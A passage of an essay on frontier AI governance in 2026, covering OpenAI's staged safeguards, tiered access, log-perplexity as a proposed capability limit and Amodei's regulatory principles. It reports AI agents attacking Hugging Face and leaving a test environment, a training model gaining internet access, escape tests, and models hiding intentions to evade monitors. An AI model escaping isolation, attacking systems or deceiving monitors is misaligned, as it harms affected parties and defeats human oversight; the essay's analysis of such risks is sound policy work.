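OpenAI moved in this direction after the attack on Hugging Face. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the reason was that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI also said it would add safeguards earlier in development. It does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November, so the 2025 thresholds seem to have remained the public standard.

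OpenAI had changed its practice by then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and reviewers ask whether its combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and its access. This closes the gap that the July attack exposed between the High and Critical levels.

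The protections form four layers, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. If employees later give a model access to the internet, internal messages and code, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system, and it continues monitoring.

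Every layer of safeguards can fail. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, reports that an error in the network's configuration gave a model in training limited internet access on September 20. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, so the test gets harder as the models get better at escaping.

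Layers of safeguards may also share a weakness. A model that can conceal its intentions may both pass an alignment test and get past a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model writes down that it intends to cheat, and it now measures how far monitors can rely on this. OpenAI still decides itself whether its argument is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but the company does not promise that it will.

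### Access in tiers

Safeguards can also depend on who is using a model. In 2024, Anthropic planned to relax some safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and whether their intended use was beneficial. A company can then serve different groups with the same model, as with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with looser and stricter safeguards, respectively.

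Toh and Jain propose extending the idea to all AI systems. Their first tier is for learning and allows anonymous use. The second is for research and development. It requires users to identify themselves, and its conditions become stricter as capability rises. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organizations could use and nobody could download. They rate each system by its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer could not move a powerful system into the first tier by calling it educational, and a system with unproven safeguards could go up a tier until the developer supplied evidence.

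This is the maximum rule again, so the jagged system would be placed in the third tier because of its cyber skill, and students would lose its help with essays. Offering two versions of the same model solves much of this problem as long as the company runs the model on its own computers. Toh and Jain add that a small model gives learners most of what they need.

Tiers work less well once similar models are free to download. On common benchmarks, the best downloadable models are an estimated three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a frontier model may therefore give defenders only months to prepare, unless all developers capable of building one follow the same rule. The gap also varies between abilities, so in biology it could be larger or smaller than the overall estimate.

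### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

The rules so far take a system's abilities as given, but some researchers propose building systems that lack part of what would make them dangerous. They distinguish autonomy (acting without human direction), generality (competence across many fields) and intelligence (how well a system performs), and want developers to limit one when the others are high. A system that designs proteins better than any person can might be safe enough if it did nothing else and acted only when asked. A general assistant could be useful with modest intelligence.

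This approach deliberately gives systems uneven capabilities, and it works best against loss of control. A system without autonomy would have difficulty pursuing its own plan, however intelligent the system was. The approach offers much less protection against misuse, because a criminal can provide the direction that the system lacks. A narrow system can also be dangerous if it specializes in designing viruses. And a customer could connect several narrow systems to a program that assigns them tasks, creating a general, autonomous system that no developer built or tested.

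The proposal is therefore most convincing when developers combine it with limits on access. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to restrict after training, because developers can withhold tools and require approval for important actions. But companies would have to resist customers who want agents that work for days without supervision.

### What giving up levels costs

A plan with three levels needs only two boundaries, while one with separate triggers, combinations and stages needs dozens of judgments, each of which can be wrong. If a developer checks 20 independent triggers and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Requiring stronger evidence for each trigger would reduce false alarms, but the developer would miss more real dangers. The developer can keep the testing manageable by starting with broad tests that take little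 work and following up with more intensive ones where something looks suspicious, although the first tests also have to detect abilities nobody expected.

Flexible rules also give more discretion to the companies that apply them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and recommends that third parties eventually decide.

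Discretion makes promises harder to enforce, though detailed promises did not last very well either. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 in full, including warning-sign tests, but released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having done so. The company replied that its 2024 revision had replaced that promise.

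In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that this makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. He nonetheless credits the company with announcing the change openly. He also reports that Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, supported the new policy and now considers specific commitments a mistake. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, leans toward Anthropic's side in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but its verdict depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

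Public goals can at least be specific. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by January 1, 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its reward program for outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on October 6 with an automated system. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic met the deadline, but they have to rely on its own comparison for the result, and the only penalty for missing the goal would have been some damage to its reputation.

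Legal duties could be firmer than companies' own safety policies, and companies address them in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk outside its scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework because it contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic's system is most flexible for internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders have the least power to enforce it there.

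## November 2026: proposals for limits on a single scale of intelligence

A company's own safety policy does not slow its competitors. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI would base its limits largely on *log-perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text or code. Most companies with frontier safety frameworks had already adopted separate thresholds for different dangers, and OpenAI's proposal would bring back a general capability level.

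### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and takes the negative logarithm. The result is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss, is the average of these errors over the *N* tokens of a test text, where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gave to the *k*th token:

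*L* = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ₖ

Perplexity is e^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, about as uncertain as it would be when choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table shows the probabilities that three hypothetical models give to the tokens in a short line of code, *return total / count*.

| Actual token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
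| total | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| / | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| count | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 2.36 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Model B is twice as good as model A at one of four tokens and no better at the other three. Model C is slightly better than A at all four. B and C have the same log-perplexity because it is an average, so it does not show whether a model improved a lot on one token or slightly on all of them.

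### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict a huge body of text, then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out what it can do. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so he wants developers to track how well the pretrained model predicts text. He also expects this measure to outlast ordinary benchmarks. Models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4.

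The third column below converts his figures into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematics problems |
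| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score can thus accompany large changes in ability. The score expected at the next stage is about as far below 0.76 as GPT-4's score is below GPT-3.5's.

Pachocki is especially concerned about AI that improves pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model that scored about 0.76. He thinks similarly sudden advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. OpenAI's scores already rose steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

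He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before anyone uses such a model. He also proposes common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no value or date for the first limit.

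On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the approach in another post on the company's website. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and propose two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

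Log-perplexity suits the second principle better than the first. A regulator only needs to rank successive models to decide when developers must show new safeguards, but limiting how far AI exceeds people also requires a human score, which OpenAI has not published. Such a score would not help much anyway, since people don't show their intelligence by guessing the next token of a program. Someone would still have to decide which human abilities to compare with the model's. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes, Altman calls limits relative to people a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

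Calling the score an approximation of IQ also hides how uneven a model's abilities can be. AI benchmark scores share a common factor, but two models with the same general score can still differ greatly in one dangerous skill.

### Four limitations

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond directly to any task people care about, and do not count advances made outside pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score.

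Comparison is difficult partly because OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict its own internal code. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most. The test uses a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other developers cannot run the test unless OpenAI gives them the code, and shared code might end up in someone's training data.

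O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model split the line of code above into two long tokens instead of four short ones, with the same total error as model A. Its log-perplexity would be 1.72 instead of 0.86. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens.

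Correcting for differences in training data is harder. A model trained mainly on biology papers might predict OpenAI's code badly and still be very good at designing pathogens. Pachocki concedes that code scores are a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If a limit based on code became binding, a developer could stay within it by training on less code. A shared test would therefore need many kinds of text, and probably separate scores for each.

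A model's log-perplexity cannot fall below some unknown score *F*, because some text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer may choose between two equally good variable names, and no model can reliably predict which. Better models can reduce only the error above *F*. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about 44 percent of that avoidable error if *F* were 0.60, but only about 15 percent if *F* were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach *F*. If so, equally spaced limits on the score would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

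### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The score does not count advances outside pretraining, which is its most important limitation for uneven systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. Yet the two models' abilities differed greatly. On the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, scored 57.

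On this reading, if developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's log-perplexity score, they could have built GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. During this period, in July 2025, OpenAI first treated a product as having High capability in biology. An industry that relied on log-perplexity alone could have missed the change that led OpenAI to add safeguards.

The scale would have given a better warning about cyberattacks. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. But he also thinks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. An alarm set at the score of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, would have gone off for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity.

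Pachocki can answer that the score measures an AI's potential. He writes that GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to draw the ability out further and create modern reasoning models. On this view, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores because much of what the newer model can do was already latent in the older one. This supports using the score to measure pretraining, but it makes a safe limit harder to choose, because developers would have had to foresee in 2023 what years of further training could draw out of a model like GPT-4.

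The chart may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not account for this. The newer models have a larger vocabulary, so they tend to use fewer, longer tokens, which usually raises the error per token. Without a correction, GPT-5.2 could look worse than it is. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve might be a measurement artifact. For instance, if the newest models had trained on code resembling OpenAI's test, they could predict it well without being better at much else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that there is little test data.

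Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and critic of AI development, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki also stresses in his post that the link between scores and abilities was not clear in advance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a limit, because they cannot infer which abilities will appear at 0.70 from those that appeared at 0.91 and 0.76.

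### A reason to stop and test

The same ignorance is also the best argument for a general measure. Separate thresholds cover only the abilities on a list, but developers can use a general measure to recognize when a model is different enough from earlier ones that they should stop and test it widely. They might learn from those tests which safeguard to add, which the general measure does not show.

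Planners can schedule tests by improvements in prediction without knowing the order in which abilities arrive, because large improvements often bring new abilities. If developers agreed to run broad tests each time log-perplexity fell by 0.03, they would test five times between 0.91 and 0.76, whatever abilities appeared along the way. Anthropic's first policy similarly scheduled tests by effective compute.

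Monitorability is a sensible condition for continuing because it does not require developers to guess the danger correctly. A developer that can see what a model is doing might catch an attack on a network, a faked research result or something it never thought to test for. But monitoring gives little protection against a thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere. Developers would still need separate thresholds to decide how strictly to protect the weights and which requests to refuse.

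Falls in log-perplexity should not be the only reason to test. A rule based only on them might have required new tests for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.2, whose score was close to GPT-4's. Also requiring tests on a regular schedule, or after any major change in later training, would fix this.

OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity together with other evaluations, but it has not specified how to combine them. If developers had to stop after crossing either kind of limit, the results of a dangerous-skills test could stop work on a model like GPT-5.2 even though its log-perplexity had hardly changed. If they had to stop only after crossing both, they could continue work on the same model.

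The evidence needed also depends on what happens when a model reaches the limit. If a false alarm leads to three weeks of testing, a rough measure may be good enough. An agreement to stop for an unknown period, until someone invents a better way to monitor models, could cost a company far more, and the company would have good reason to ask why the limit is 0.70 and not 0.66.

### Support for publishing the scores

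METR's Ajeya Cotra supports the proposal and calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, is unsure whether perplexity is the right metric for slowing development but considers it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power does not account for these gains, while log-perplexity falls when pretraining methods improve.

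Mowshowitz, who collected these replies, thinks pretraining is at most half the picture but still wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores. He thinks the scores would be useful even if nobody could compare them between companies, because the trend among one company's models matters most at first. He criticizes Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative metric. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, suspects METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, although he has no inside information.

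O'Shei welcomes the data but rejects the limit. He wants developers to test models in isolated environments and check which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during such a test, and a prediction score could not have shown that they would leave the test environment. His alternative depends on testers choosing the right situations, and Pachocki hopes to reduce that dependence.

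### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as Altman and Brockman published theirs. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He outlines a law with five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to companies at the frontier.

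Under the first three, companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would check it for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. These rules depend very little on a model's general level, because the law would have to define a frontier model but would not have to determine whether it was "human-level".

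Under the fourth principle, a speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one purpose is to give human researchers time to study the new model. The wait would not depend on anyone knowing in advance which abilities the researchers will find.

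Deciding whether the wait applies still requires comparing levels of capability, because someone must judge whether a model is "much more capable". If the agency used an average, a model that was only slightly better overall but far better at AI research might not trigger the wait, and its developer could immediately use it to build a successor. The agency could avoid this by also comparing models on AI research alone.

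A 90-day wait could make a considerable difference at the current pace. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, on average at most about two months apart. If each had counted as a large enough improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would have lasted at least about as long as the gap between models. Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days. The exception for safety work could also help alignment research catch up, since safety researchers would get the newest model first. However, safety research and other AI research share many engineering tools, so regulators would need to track how the results were used.

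Under the fifth principle, regulators could block a model's training or deployment if the model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, for which he gives no values. The agency could choose one general level, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, or a separate threshold for each danger. That choice would largely determine how well the rule handled uneven systems.

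Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. The length of the delay depends on the state of its safeguards, so Anthropic can set it without estimating the next model's capability level.

### A trigger based on harm

Anthropic had taken a different approach in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

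Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to the Department of Commerce. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

This trigger depends on how much damage a system could cause, not on its capability level. The jagged system with a score of 95 in cyber could meet it however badly it planned, as long as its attacks, perhaps with a criminal's help, could do enough damage. That damage is hard to estimate before it happens. "Could cause" might mean a one in ten chance or one in a million, and developers cannot yet calculate such risks reliably. The trigger would also miss a harm that came from none of the three listed dangers.

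The court procedure would make it hard for the government to act as a precaution. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real, which is much harder when tests are inconclusive. The draft also applied to release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during development. Amodei's November principles cover training and internal use as well as release.

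| Proposal | Trigger | Does it depend on a general level? |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | A log-perplexity score, with other measurements | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people | How far AI exceeds people | Yes, and it needs a human comparison |
| Amodei's risk assessments | Start of training, internal use or release | Only to define a frontier model |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | A large gain in capability over earlier models | Yes, unless regulators compare research skill separately |
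| Amodei's link between progress and safeguards | Capability thresholds that an agency would set | Depends on the agency's choice |
| Anthropic's October draft | Possible deaths, injuries or damage | No |

### Doubts about enforcement

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a December 2 reply, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but does not see how a law could specify an assessment that a determined company could not easily game. He adds that the major companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless the results had consequences. He also writes that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

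A limit on log-perplexity would have similar problems. A company would calculate the score on its own computers, possibly months before outsiders knew the model existed. Evaluators inside the company could run the test themselves only if they had access to the pretrained model.

Some legislators want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes this as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If that is the test, the ban would depend more on danger than on intelligence, and it could cover a system that is worse than people at many things. If "superintelligent" means better than people at nearly everything, a system with a few uncontrollable abilities and several ordinary weaknesses would remain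 legal.
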